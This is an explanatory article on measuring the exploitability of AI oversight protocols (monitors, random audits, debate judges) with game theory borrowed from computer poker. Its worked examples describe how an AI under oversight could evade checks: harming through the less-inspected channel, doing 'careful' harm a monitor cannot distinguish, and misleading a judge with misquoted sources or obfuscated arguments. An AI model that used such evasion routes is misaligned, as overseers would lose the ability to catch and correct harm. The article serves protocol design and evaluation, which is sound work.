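# Measuring how exploitable AI oversight protocols are with approximate best responses

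## Background: games with hidden information and AI oversight

An AI oversight protocol is a fixed set of rules by which people or trusted AI systems check, judge or limit the work of another AI system. Examples are a monitor that scores an AI's actions, an audit of a sample of its output, and a debate in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Researchers can treat a protocol as one player's strategy in a game, with the overseen AI as the opponent, and ask how well the best possible opponent would do against it. The protocol's exploitability is the difference between its result against that opponent and the result that optimal play would have guaranteed.

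In most games of practical interest, nobody can compute the best possible opponent. Researchers instead use an approximate best response, which is an opponent found by limited search or training. Its winnings are a lower bound on those of the best possible opponent. The method and much of the vocabulary come from computer poker.

### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The table shows the payoffs to the player who picks the row. The player who picks the column gets the same payoffs with the sign reversed.

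| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A strategy, or policy, specifies the probability that a player takes each action, for everything the player may have observed. In rock-paper-scissors, players observe nothing before they act, so a strategy is just three probabilities. Someone who always plays rock has the strategy (1, 0, 0), and someone who picks uniformly at random has (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

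A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent strategy. Suppose a player picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws the rest, gaining 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per round on average. Always playing rock would gain nothing on average, and always playing scissors would lose 1/4. Paper is therefore the best response, and the rock-heavy strategy's worst-case value is −1/4, its average payoff against a best response. A best response never has to randomise, because each action has a definite average payoff against a fixed strategy, and mixing in a worse action lowers the average.

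A player who wants protection against every opponent may need to randomize. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Always playing the same move has a worst-case value of −1, while choosing uniformly at random has a worst-case value of 0 because no reply can beat it on average.

The same example gives the idea behind the central theorem of the subject. If the row player had to announce a move and the column player could then answer, the row player would get −1 every time. If the column player had to announce first, the row player would get +1. Now let the announcer name only the probabilities and keep the actual draw secret. The announcer names one third for each move, no answer gains anything, and the result is 0 whoever has to speak first. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that the gap closes in this way in every finite two-player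 zero-sum game. If u(σ, τ) stands for the row player's average payoff when that player uses strategy σ and the opponent uses τ, then

$$v = \max_{\sigma}\min_{\tau} u(\sigma,\tau) = \min_{\tau}\max_{\sigma} u(\sigma,\tau)$$

The number v is the game value, also known as the minimax value: what a player can guarantee with optimal play.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium strategies are exactly the ones that guarantee the game value, so "equilibrium strategy" and "optimal strategy" mean the same thing. Schmid gives small counterexamples where this equivalence fails, either because there are three players or because the payoffs do not add up to a constant. This matters for oversight because an AI system's gain need not equal its overseer's loss, so modeling oversight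 as a zero-sum game is an assumption.

An equilibrium strategy is also purely defensive. In rock-paper-scissors, uniform random play wins as often as it loses, on average, against every opponent, including one who always plays rock.

### Hidden information

An information set is a group of situations that a player cannot distinguish based on what they have observed, and in which they must therefore act the same way. For example, suppose the row player in rock-paper-scissors writes a move on a slip of paper and turns it face down before the column player chooses. This is equivalent to both players moving at the same time. The column player is in one of three situations but cannot tell which, so the three form a single information set. If the slip were face up, each situation would be its own information set, and the column player would win every round.

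Kuhn poker, a toy game with a deck of one jack, one queen and one king, has the same feature in a form closer to real card games. Each player puts in a chip, gets one card and may bet one more chip. A player holding the queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king. Whether to call a bet depends on how likely each card is, which depends on how the opponent plays each one. If the opponent bets only with the king, a player with the queen can safely fold to every bet. If the opponent sometimes bluffs with the jack, a bet no longer proves that they hold the king. Games with hidden information may have no optimal strategy that avoids randomising, whereas chess, where both players see the whole board, always has one.

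### Heads-up Texas hold'em

Researchers developed most of these methods on two-player ("heads-up") Texas hold'em. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper on their poker program of the same name, sets out the rules. Each hand starts with two forced bets. Whoever is in the dealer's position pays the small blind, and the opponent pays double that amount, called the big blind. Both players receive two private cards, face down, from an ordinary deck of 52. Four rounds of betting follow, with three public cards dealt face up before the second round, one before the third and one before the fourth. On their turn, a player may fold, giving up the hand and all the chips bet so far; call, matching the opponent's bet; or raise, matching it and adding more. If nobody folds, the players show their cards, and the player with the better five-card hand, made from their own two cards and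 the five public ones, wins the pot. The players then swap positions for the next hand.

The usual unit for results is a thousandth of a big blind per hand (mBB/h). A player who immediately folds every hand loses 1,000 mBB in one position and 500 in the other, an average of 750 mBB/h. By a common rule of thumb, a professional should aim to win at least 50 mBB/h. Because the players alternate positions, the game value over a pair of hands is zero, so scoring doesn't require knowing the value of either position.

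In limit hold'em every bet has a fixed size, and a round allows at most four bets. In no-limit hold'em a player may bet any whole number of chips from a set minimum up to everything they have left. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts the exact number of information sets, or decision points, in the versions played at the Annual Computer Poker Competition, and finds 3.19 × 10¹⁴ for limit and 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ for no-limit. Most of the difference comes from the choice of bet sizes. In 2009 the competition's no-limit game gave each player 200 big blinds of $2 each and had about 1.4 × 10⁴⁸ information sets. The next year the competitors kept the 200 big blinds but made each worth $100, which let players divide their money more finely and raised the count by more than 100 orders of magnitude.

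Johanson also calculated that a standard solving algorithm would need 523 terabytes of memory for limit hold'em, if hands that differ only in suit count as one, and about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes for the larger no-limit game (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes). Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, report that a program called Cepheus essentially solved limit hold'em in 2015, with more than 900 processor-years of computing and a strategy that fills 11 terabytes.

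### Why match results were not enough

Teams have entered programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition since 2006. They have usually shrunk the game by grouping similar hands and, in no-limit, allowing only a few bet sizes. They have then approximated an equilibrium of the smaller game and used the resulting strategy in the full game, hoping it would be close to an equilibrium there too. For years, they could test this only by playing matches.

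Matches are a poor test of this. Luck plays a large part in each hand. Schmid notes that competitions between programs have often needed millions of data points to get a statistically significant result, which is far harder to arrange with human players. When professionals played DeepStack, the raw result of each player who finished the 3,000-hand match had a 95% confidence interval of at least ±575 mBB/h, more than ten times the margin a professional hopes to win by. Moravčík and colleagues narrowed this a good deal with a statistical correction for luck. Results can also be circular, with program A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Lisý and Bowling also point out that a tournament ranks programs only relative to the other entrants.

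Playing more hands would not fix the most serious problem, which is that match results can fail to show how exploitable a player is. Moravčík and colleagues illustrate this with a rock-paper-scissors match between a player using an exact equilibrium strategy and one who almost always plays rock. The two tie on average however long they play, even though an opponent who always played paper would beat the second player in almost every round.

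Real programs behaved in much the same way. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, found a way to compute the exact best response in limit hold'em and applied it to seven entrants from the 2010 competition. The entrants' exploitability ranged from 135 to 422 mBB/h. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, could lose 300 mBB/h to a best response. A version of Hyperborean lost to Rockhopper by only 3 mBB/h in direct play, but its exploitability was 135 mBB/h, less than half of Rockhopper's. PULPO lost to Rockhopper by 9 mBB/h and had an exploitability of 399 mBB/h, yet it won the part of the competition that rewarded taking the most chips from the other entrants.

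The tournament results were still a valid measure of success against that year's field. Johanson and colleagues themselves thought it unlikely that an opponent could win the full amount from a strategy without knowing it completely in advance. But the results were little help to a builder who wanted to know how far a program was from optimal.

### Monitors, audits and debates

People who supervise AI systems face a similar gap between ordinary and worst-case performance, and it widens as the systems improve. Much of the research on this supervision is called scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. As the systems become more capable, the supervisors' judgement becomes less reliable while more depends on it.

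A monitor is a program, often an AI model, that reads what another AI system does and scores how suspicious it looks. A score above some threshold may block the action or send it to a person. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a monitor in daily use at OpenAI. After a coding agent finishes a session, a second model reviews the tools it used and the reasoning it wrote down, and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts such monitoring among several techniques that largely work on current systems, but warns that they depend on features of those systems that may not last, such as reasoning in readable text.

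An audit checks less of the work, but more thoroughly. If a careful review takes an expert an hour and the AI system produces a thousand pieces of work a day, the overseer might draw twenty at random for experts to review. The draw has to be random, like a rock-paper-scissors player's moves, because an AI system that could predict which pieces the experts would review could do careful work on those and whatever it liked on the rest.

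In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018, hoping that a judge who could not find the flaw in an argument alone would recognise it once the other, equally capable debater pointed it out. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a debate protocol as the rules of a game, which constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments.

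In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran debates of this kind on little-known developments in science and technology. One copy of a model argued for a true statement and another copy argued for a false one, each in three turns of at most 100 words. Non-expert human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. This is good evidence that debate can help people, but like a match result in poker, it is an average against one particular opponent. The debaters followed written instructions and were not trained against these judges, so the result does not show what a debater that had learned the judges' weaknesses could do.

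All three protocols can be described as games. The overseer's strategy is a rule that maps what it has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A monitor's rule is its scoring rule and threshold, an auditor's is its sampling probabilities, and a judge's is its way of deciding. Once the overseer has fixed its strategy, the AI system under oversight, or the debater arguing for the false answer, can look for a best response. Information is hidden from both sides, as in poker. If a harmless session and a harmful one look the same to a monitor, they lie in the same information set, and the monitor has to treat them alike. The AI system may not know which pieces of its work an auditor will open.

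Some researchers already set up their work explicitly in this form. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in a two-player game in which a generator proposes a solution to a mathematics problem and a critic argues that it is wrong. The judge is a weaker model that receives no training, so its strategy stays the same. It votes eight times. The generator's payoff is the share r of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. These payoffs add up to one, but subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum without changing any best response. In *Games for AI Control*, Griffin, Thomson and colleagues (2026) give a formal model of testing deployment safeguards more generally, and it reduces to a zero-sum game with partial observation.

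## What exploitability measures

### Worst-case value and exploitability

In the notation of the previous section, the worst-case value of a strategy σ is

$$w(\sigma) = \min_{\tau} u(\sigma,\tau)$$

and exploitability is the distance from there up to the game value v:

$$e(\sigma) = v - w(\sigma)$$

No strategy can guarantee more than v, so exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when σ is optimal. The rock-heavy player of the previous section has a worst-case value of −1/4 in a game whose value is 0, so its exploitability is 1/4. That number depends only on the strategy and the rules, not on which opponents the player faces.

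### An overseer with two channels

Suppose an AI system can do harm through one of two channels, A or B, and its overseer has time to inspect only one of them. Inspecting a channel always catches harm on it. The overseer's loss from undetected harm is 1 on channel A and 2 on channel B. The overseer inspects A with probability q and B otherwise. The AI system may know q, but not which channel the overseer has picked.

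If the AI system uses A, the overseer misses the harm with probability 1 − q and loses 1 − q on average. If it uses B, the overseer misses the harm with probability q and loses 2q on average. A best-responding AI system picks whichever is larger, so the worst-case loss is

$$L(q) = \max(1-q,\; 2q)$$

Raising q makes A safer and B more dangerous. The larger of the two losses is smallest when they are equal, at 1 − q = 2q, which gives q = 1/3 and a loss of 2/3 on either channel. The overseer should therefore inspect B twice as often as A. The game value is −2/3 as a payoff to the overseer, and the exploitability of any other q is L(q) − 2/3.

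| Probability q of inspecting A | Loss if harm is on A | Loss if harm is on B | Worst-case loss | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4/3 |

An overseer who tosses a coin (q = 1/2) loses 1 on average to an AI system that always uses B, which is 1/3 above the lowest average loss the overseer can guarantee. Always inspecting B is completely predictable but no more exploitable, because the AI system's best response is to use A every time, which also causes a loss of 1.

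Suppose a tester measures the exploitability of the coin-tossing overseer by trying to do harm only on channel A. The average loss is 0.5, which is a correct lower bound on the worst-case loss of 1. But even an optimal overseer would lose 2/3 to a best response, so the test shows only that exploitability is at least 0.5 − 2/3 = −1/6. Exploitability cannot be negative, so the tester learns nothing from this bound. If the tester had tried channel B, the measured loss would have been 1, giving the full exploitability of 1/3.

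In any game, a test attack is evidence of exploitability only if it makes the overseer lose more than optimal play would have allowed. A tester cannot tell whether it does without at least a rough estimate of the game value.

### NashConv

The game value is often unavailable. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, note that computing it is in general as hard as computing an optimal strategy. Researchers who build game-playing programs usually get around this by evaluating a pair of strategies, one for each player. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use a measure called NashConv. It is the total that the players would gain if each switched to a best response while the other stayed put. In a two-player zero-sum game, the gain of the player using σ and the gain of the player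 using τ are the two brackets below:

$$\text{NashConv}(\sigma,\tau) = \Big[\max_{\sigma'} u(\sigma',\tau) - u(\sigma,\tau)\Big] + \Big[u(\sigma,\tau) - \min_{\tau'} u(\sigma,\tau')\Big]$$

The current payoff u(σ, τ) cancels, which leaves the difference between two best-response values. Adding and subtracting v then shows what that difference contains:

$$\max_{\sigma'} u(\sigma',\tau) - \min_{\tau'} u(\sigma,\tau') = \Big[\max_{\sigma'} u(\sigma',\tau) - v\Big] + \Big[v - w(\sigma)\Big]$$

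The last bracket is the exploitability of σ, and the one before it is the exploitability of τ. NashConv is therefore the sum of the two players' exploitabilities, and we can calculate it from two best responses without knowing v.

However, NashConv does not show how much of the total is each player's exploitability. Suppose that both sides in the inspection game choose by tossing a coin. The overseer's losses in the four combinations are 0, 2, 1 and 0, which average 3/4. The AI system could raise this average to 1 by always using B, a gain of 1/4. The overseer could lower it to 1/2 by always inspecting B, also a gain of 1/4. NashConv is the sum of these gains, 1/2. The game value is 2/3, so the overseer's exploitability is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the AI system's is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. These also add up to 1/2, but they cannot be calculated from the two gains alone.

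How NashConv splits between the two players matters less in poker, because a program plays both positions and the game value over a pair of hands is zero. In oversight, the overseer and the AI system have different jobs and different actions, and only the overseer's share measures how exploitable the protocol is. NashConv is never smaller than that share, so it is a useful upper bound.

Half of NashConv has no such property, but many papers report it. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) defines exploitability as the difference between the two best-response values divided by two. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) likewise divides the total gain by the number of players. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) calls the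 undivided sum "exploitability". Under these definitions, the two coin-tossers have an exploitability of 1/4 (divided) or 1/2 (undivided), while the overseer's own exploitability is 1/3. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which quantity each one reports.

In some games, the players' payoffs add up to a constant other than zero. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) call these constant-sum games in *OpenSpiel*, a software library for research on games. NashConv can still be defined as the total of the players' gains, but anyone who computes it by adding the two players' best-response payoffs must then subtract the constant. That constant is one in the generator-and-critic game of Kenton and colleagues.

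### An unexploitable protocol may still be unsafe

Exploitability compares a protocol with the best one available in the same game. If the game is bad for the overseer, a protocol can have zero exploitability and still allow a lot of harm.

For example, suppose an inspection in the inspection game catches harm on the inspected channel only half the time. The average loss is then 1 − q/2 from harm on A and 1 + q from harm on B. The overseer minimizes its worst-case loss by always inspecting B (q = 0), which makes the average loss 1 on either channel. This overseer is unexploitable, but its worst-case loss is the same as that of the coin-tosser with perfect inspections, whose exploitability is 1/3.

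The coin-tosser can cut the worst-case loss by a third just by changing q. A better rule wouldn't help the other overseer, who needs to change the game through better inspections, more inspections, or an AI system with fewer channels. Someone deciding whether to deploy an AI system should look at the worst-case loss, because that is the harm they have to be ready for. Exploitability is more useful to the protocol's designer, because it shows how much a better rule could reduce that loss with the same tools.

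Poker researchers seldom have to distinguish a strategy's worst-case loss from its exploitability, because the two are equal when the value of the game is zero.

### Detection rates on a fixed test set

Developers often report the share of known attacks in a test set that a monitor catches. In game-theoretic terms, the test set is one fixed opponent strategy, and this detection rate measures how well the monitor does against that strategy alone.

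Suppose inspections are perfect again and a test set has 100 attempts at harm, 90 on channel A and 10 on channel B. An overseer that always inspects A catches 90 of them and loses 0.2 per attempt, while the optimal overseer, with q = 1/3, catches about 37 and loses 0.67. The first overseer looks far better on this test, but its worst-case loss is 2, three times the optimal overseer's, because an AI system that knows the rule will always use B. Tuning an overseer on this test set would make it more exploitable, since always inspecting A is the best response to this mix of attacks.

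The mix might accurately reflect past attempts, and the 90% figure is the relevant one if the AI systems under oversight do not adapt to the protocol. It stops being relevant once an AI system can choose its channel based on the protocol.

### Head-to-head results

Playing a protocol against a strong opponent also falls short of finding its worst case, even when that opponent plays almost perfectly. Timbers and colleagues tested this on Leduc poker, a small game with a six-card deck. They played an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) against a strategy very close to equilibrium. Like uniform play in rock-paper-scissors, that strategy was purely defensive, and it won 0.72 chips per game. The agent's NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player who acts at random. NashConv adds up a best response's winnings from both positions, so a best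 response would have won about 2.39 chips per game. The near-equilibrium strategy won only 30% of that.

Selecting programs by their match results can increase their exploitability. Li and colleagues had language models write and revise game-playing programs, and kept those that scored well against a series of fixed opponents. One resulting component guessed an opponent's hidden cards or dice from the opponent's actions. Switching it on raised the halved version of exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in liar's dice. Li and colleagues explain that a worst-case opponent can choose actions that mislead such a component.

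### Elo ratings

Many evaluations condense match results into Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one beats the other. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied this to games between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and a model that tries to get past it, which they call Houdini. If their ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard wins with probability

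$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time. If it is rated 400 points lower, the odds are ten to one against it, and it wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues had language models play both roles in nearly every pairing, and gave each model two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, chosen to best fit the observed win rates. They then related these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Their formula for this relation is a line with a flat stretch at either end, because a model below some level of ability cannot play the game at all, and a model above some higher level has nothing left to improve. They first checked this shape on a simple counting game with a known optimal strategy.

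The four oversight games were a party game in which villagers try to find a hidden enemy among them, a debate before a judge, a review of code for deliberate faults, and a role-played scenario in which a monitor tries to keep an AI system contained. The effect of general ability varied by game. In debate, more capable models were better judges but hardly more successful debaters. In the code game, attackers gained more from extra ability than reviewers did.

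Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points above the overseer in general ability. They let the overseer work through a chain, in which it supervises a slightly stronger model, which then supervises an even stronger one. Oversight succeeds only if every link succeeds, so they multiplied the links' success rates and chose the number of links that gave the highest overall success rate.

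| Game | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Party game | 13.5% |
| Code review | 10.0% |
| Containment scenario | 9.4% |

Even the highest figure is hardly encouraging, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The estimates are also less certain than their decimals suggest, because they assume that the lines stay straight beyond the range tested. The models date from early 2025 or before, and their general ratings run from 1103 to 1377. The largest gap between any two is therefore 274 points, while the estimates are for a gap of 400.

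These figures don't establish a worst case, because the models playing Houdini followed prompts and were not trained to beat a given Guard. A trained opponent might well push the success rates lower. Engels and colleagues say that fine-tuned adversaries would make a more realistic test, but that they could not fine-tune many of the models because these were proprietary. The figures also don't measure exploitability, since nobody knows the game values. A 9.4% success rate could be close to the best that any overseer can do in that game, or far below it.

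A more fundamental problem is that ratings reflect average results, so they can hide an overseer's worst case. Suppose two overseers each play the same two attackers equally often. The first wins half its games against each attacker. The second always beats one and always loses to the other. Both win half their games overall, so a fit of this kind gives them the same rating, although their worst-case win rates are 50% and 0%. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves the general result for players who all meet one another. Once the ratings have settled, they match only each player's total wins, and many different tables of results have the same totals.

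If rock, paper and scissors are rated as three players, Elo gives them all the same rating and so predicts an even contest between paper and rock, even though paper always wins. Balduzzi and colleagues found a milder cycle among real Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second version beat a program called Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

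Ratings also depend on who else is in the pool. A player's rating rises if someone adds copies of an opponent it beats. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that when players' strengths do not follow the consistent order that Elo assumes, long-run ratings depend on how often each pair of players meets. Simple averages have the same weakness. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) gives an example from a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they choose the same move. Averaging over all opponents ranks rock first and the equilibrium strategy second from last, but if most of the population plays something close to paper, scissors moves to the top. Similarly, adding easily caught attackers to an evaluation would improve an oversight protocol's rating without changing its worst-case performance.

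Other rating methods, such as *Deviation Ratings*, can handle cycles and copies, and they compare the players in the pool more fairly. None of them can account for an attacker who isn't in the pool.

### Players who can always be beaten

Exploitability can fail to distinguish good players from bad ones, as Timbers and colleagues illustrate with an example from chess. A strong program that loses to one particularly clever line of play is better than a program that resigns on the first move, but both are maximally exploitable because a best response beats them every time.

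The problem is worst in games like chess and Go, where nothing is hidden. If a program always makes the same move in the same position, an opponent who has found one winning line can repeat it forever. Exploitability is then hardly different whether the program has one weakness or a thousand. Where players hide information and randomise, exploitability usually varies gradually, as it does for the two-channel overseer. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports such a gradual change for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game liar's poker. Opponents trained specifically to beat Solly won about 1.0 units per round from an early version and about 0.25 from versions with much more training.

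When exploitability is all or nothing, Timbers and colleagues propose also measuring how hard the exploit is to find, for instance by how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win. They tried this on an AlphaZero-style Go program, which learns by playing against itself and simulates possible continuations before each move. Their trained opponent learned to beat the program however many simulations the program ran, but took significantly longer when the program ran more, a difference that exploitability alone would not show.

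In Go, the opponent won by getting the program to end the game while hopelessly trapped stones were still on the board. Human players would have removed those stones and counted the game as a win for the program, but the software's scoring rules did not remove them. Whether this is a serious flaw depends on whether the software's rules or the human convention should decide who won. A protocol designer faces the same question when an AI system wins on a technicality in the scoring rule.

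Effort is also hard to measure because it depends on the searcher as well as the target. In chess, the same method found a way to beat a version of a program from early in its training but failed against later versions. Timbers and colleagues thought it failed because their opponent had never won a game by chance and so had no successes to learn from. They did not conclude that the later versions were sound. A different method, or a hint from someone who knew the program, might have quickly led to a win.

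How much weight to give the effort needed to find an exploit depends on what the AI system can do before it acts. A judge who falls for one rare argument is safer than a judge who believes anything, as long as the debater has few chances to discover that argument. If the debater can practise against a copy of the judge, or if someone has already published the argument, the difficulty of finding it no longer protects anyone, and it is correct to rate the two judges alike.

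## How a monitor or a debate is written down as a game

The rules of the two-channel inspection game were given, but for a real protocol someone has to choose whose strategy stays fixed, who the opponent is, what each side observes, what it may do, and how to score the outcome. The same monitor or judge can have very different worst cases under different choices. The table shows one reasonable set of choices for each of two protocols.

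| | Monitor with a limited audit budget | Debate with a frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| **What stays fixed** | The monitor and the rule for choosing which sessions to review | The judge model and its instructions |
| **Opponent** | The AI system under oversight | The debater who defends a wrong answer |
| **What the overseer observes** | A label for every session, and the full content of reviewed sessions | The question and the debaters' visible text |
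| **What the opponent observes** | Its task and the review rule, but not which sessions the reviewers will draw | The question, the earlier turns and its own private reasoning |
| **Opponent's actions** | Harmless work, or one of several kinds of harm | Any text that fits the order of turns and the word limit |
| **Overseer's loss** | Harm that no reviewer catches | Wrong answers that the judge accepts |

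### A monitor with a limited audit budget

Suppose an AI system completes 1,000 sessions of work a day. Experts have time to review 240 of them, and a review always catches harm. A monitor labels 200 sessions suspicious and 800 ordinary, even on a day when all of them are harmless. The experts review every suspicious session and choose the other 40 at random from the ordinary ones, so each ordinary session has a 5% chance of review.

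The AI system can do harm crudely or carefully. The monitor labels crude harm suspicious 90% of the time, and careful harm 20% of the time, the same rate as for harmless work. One harmful session hardly changes the day's counts, so the overseer catches crude harm with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 90.5% and careful harm with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24%. If both do the same damage, the AI system's best response is to do harm carefully.

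Reviewing 240 sessions chosen at random would also catch careful harm 24% of the time. No review rule can do better against this kind of harm, because the monitor's label carries no information about it. If the experts review suspicious sessions with probability x and ordinary ones with probability y, they catch careful harm with probability 0.2x + 0.8y, which the budget caps at 0.24. Raising the worst-case catch rate would take a better monitor or more reviewers.

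*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating problems of this kind as Stackelberg security games. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and responds. In the security version, a defender spreads limited inspections over a set of targets, and an attacker who knows each target's chance of being inspected picks one. The US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to schedule patrols.

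Each target t has four payoffs, two for the defender and two for the attacker, depending on whether the defender has covered it. If the defender covers t with probability c, the two players' average payoffs from an attack there are

$$c\,U_d^{\text{cov}}(t) + (1-c)\,U_d^{\text{unc}}(t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad c\,U_a^{\text{cov}}(t) + (1-c)\,U_a^{\text{unc}}(t)$$

The attacker chooses the target where its own average payoff is highest, and the defender chooses the coverage anticipating this. The game is zero-sum only when one side's gains equal the other's losses. For an organisation that tests AI models, the targets might be subject areas such as coding, where mistakes may be common but mild, and medicine, where they may be rarer but far more harmful. Kim and colleagues consider the payoffs hard to estimate and see no obvious way to divide a task with many connected steps into separate targets.

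### A debate with a frozen judge

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) defines a debate protocol as a set of permitted strategies for each of two debaters and a verifier that turns the finished exchange into a number V between −1 and 1. One debater receives V and the other −V. In practice, the verifier might be a judge model with its prompts and surrounding software, and the strategy sets might contain all language models of a certain size.

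The mathematics debates of Kenton and colleagues fit this description. The generator reads the question, reasons in private and writes a visible solution. The critic sees the question and the solution but not the private reasoning, and writes a critique. In a longer version, the generator then adds a rebuttal. Critiques and rebuttals are limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge reads only the visible text and decides whether the final answer is correct rather than whether the reasoning is sound.

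The two debaters compete for the judge's votes, but those votes do not measure the judge's accuracy. A debater that wins every vote may have been right every time or fooled the judge every time. To measure how exploitable the judge is, a tester needs a second payoff, such as the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and needs the correct answers to calculate it. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to evaluate their debates, because an overseer who had them in real life would not need a judge.

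### Three questions about a debate

An error rate for a debate can measure three different things. Suppose a speaker can defend a wrong answer with either a faulty calculation or a misquoted source, and a critic can check only the arithmetic or only the source. The table gives the probability that the judge accepts the wrong answer.

| Speaker's argument | No critic | Critic checks the arithmetic | Critic checks the source |
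|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty calculation | 90% | 20% | 70% |
| Misquoted source | 60% | 50% | 10% |

With no critic, the speaker's best choice is to present the faulty calculation, which the judge accepts 90% of the time.

Fixing the critic's strategy lets us measure how badly a speaker can mislead the judge and critic together. If the critic always checks the arithmetic, the speaker's best strategy is to misquote a source, which succeeds 50% of the time.

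When both debaters play optimally, the critic reads the argument and then chooses the right check. The speaker can do no better than the faulty calculation, which now succeeds 20% of the time.

Write a(s, c) for the probability that the judge accepts the wrong answer when the speaker uses strategy s and the critic uses c, and let c₀ be the critic that the overseer actually has. Then

$$\max_s \min_c\, a(s,c) \;\le\; \max_s\, a(s,c_0)$$

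because a critic with a free choice can always choose c₀. A low error rate under optimal play therefore says nothing reassuring about a particular critic. The table also leaves out the opposite error. When the speaker is right, the critic gains by getting the judge to reject a correct answer, so a full test needs a best response for the critic as well.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) compare protocols with one speaker and with two in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. In "propaganda" the judge hears one argument, and in "consultancy" it can also question the speaker. They score each protocol by log p_T − log p_F, where p_T is the probability the judge gives the speaker's answer when the speaker argues for the truth, and p_F is the probability when the speaker argues for a falsehood. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. They prefer this score to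 the judge's accuracy because a judge who believed everything would look accurate if the models mostly told the truth.

A positive score means the speaker does better by being honest than by lying, which matters when the judge's verdicts are used as a training signal. The score does not measure the worst case, because the speaker only follows instructions and has not been trained against this judge.

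Most debate theory concerns optimal play, which depends heavily on the debaters' computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can quickly test the number and see that it is not prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. The critic knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which, and no known method does that in a reasonable time. This kind of argument, called an obfuscated argument, would defeat a real critic but not one with unlimited computing power.

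Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by having the critic estimate probabilities. A prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the critic, now called the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover must pick one of these probabilities to debate further and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of q subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each a 1/q chance of being false, and the prover cannot point to a large error. They prove that an honest estimator can, on average, keep a dishonest prover from gaining any real advantage, and that it needs not much more computing than the prover to do so. An honest prover can win if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims are unlikely to overturn the conclusion.

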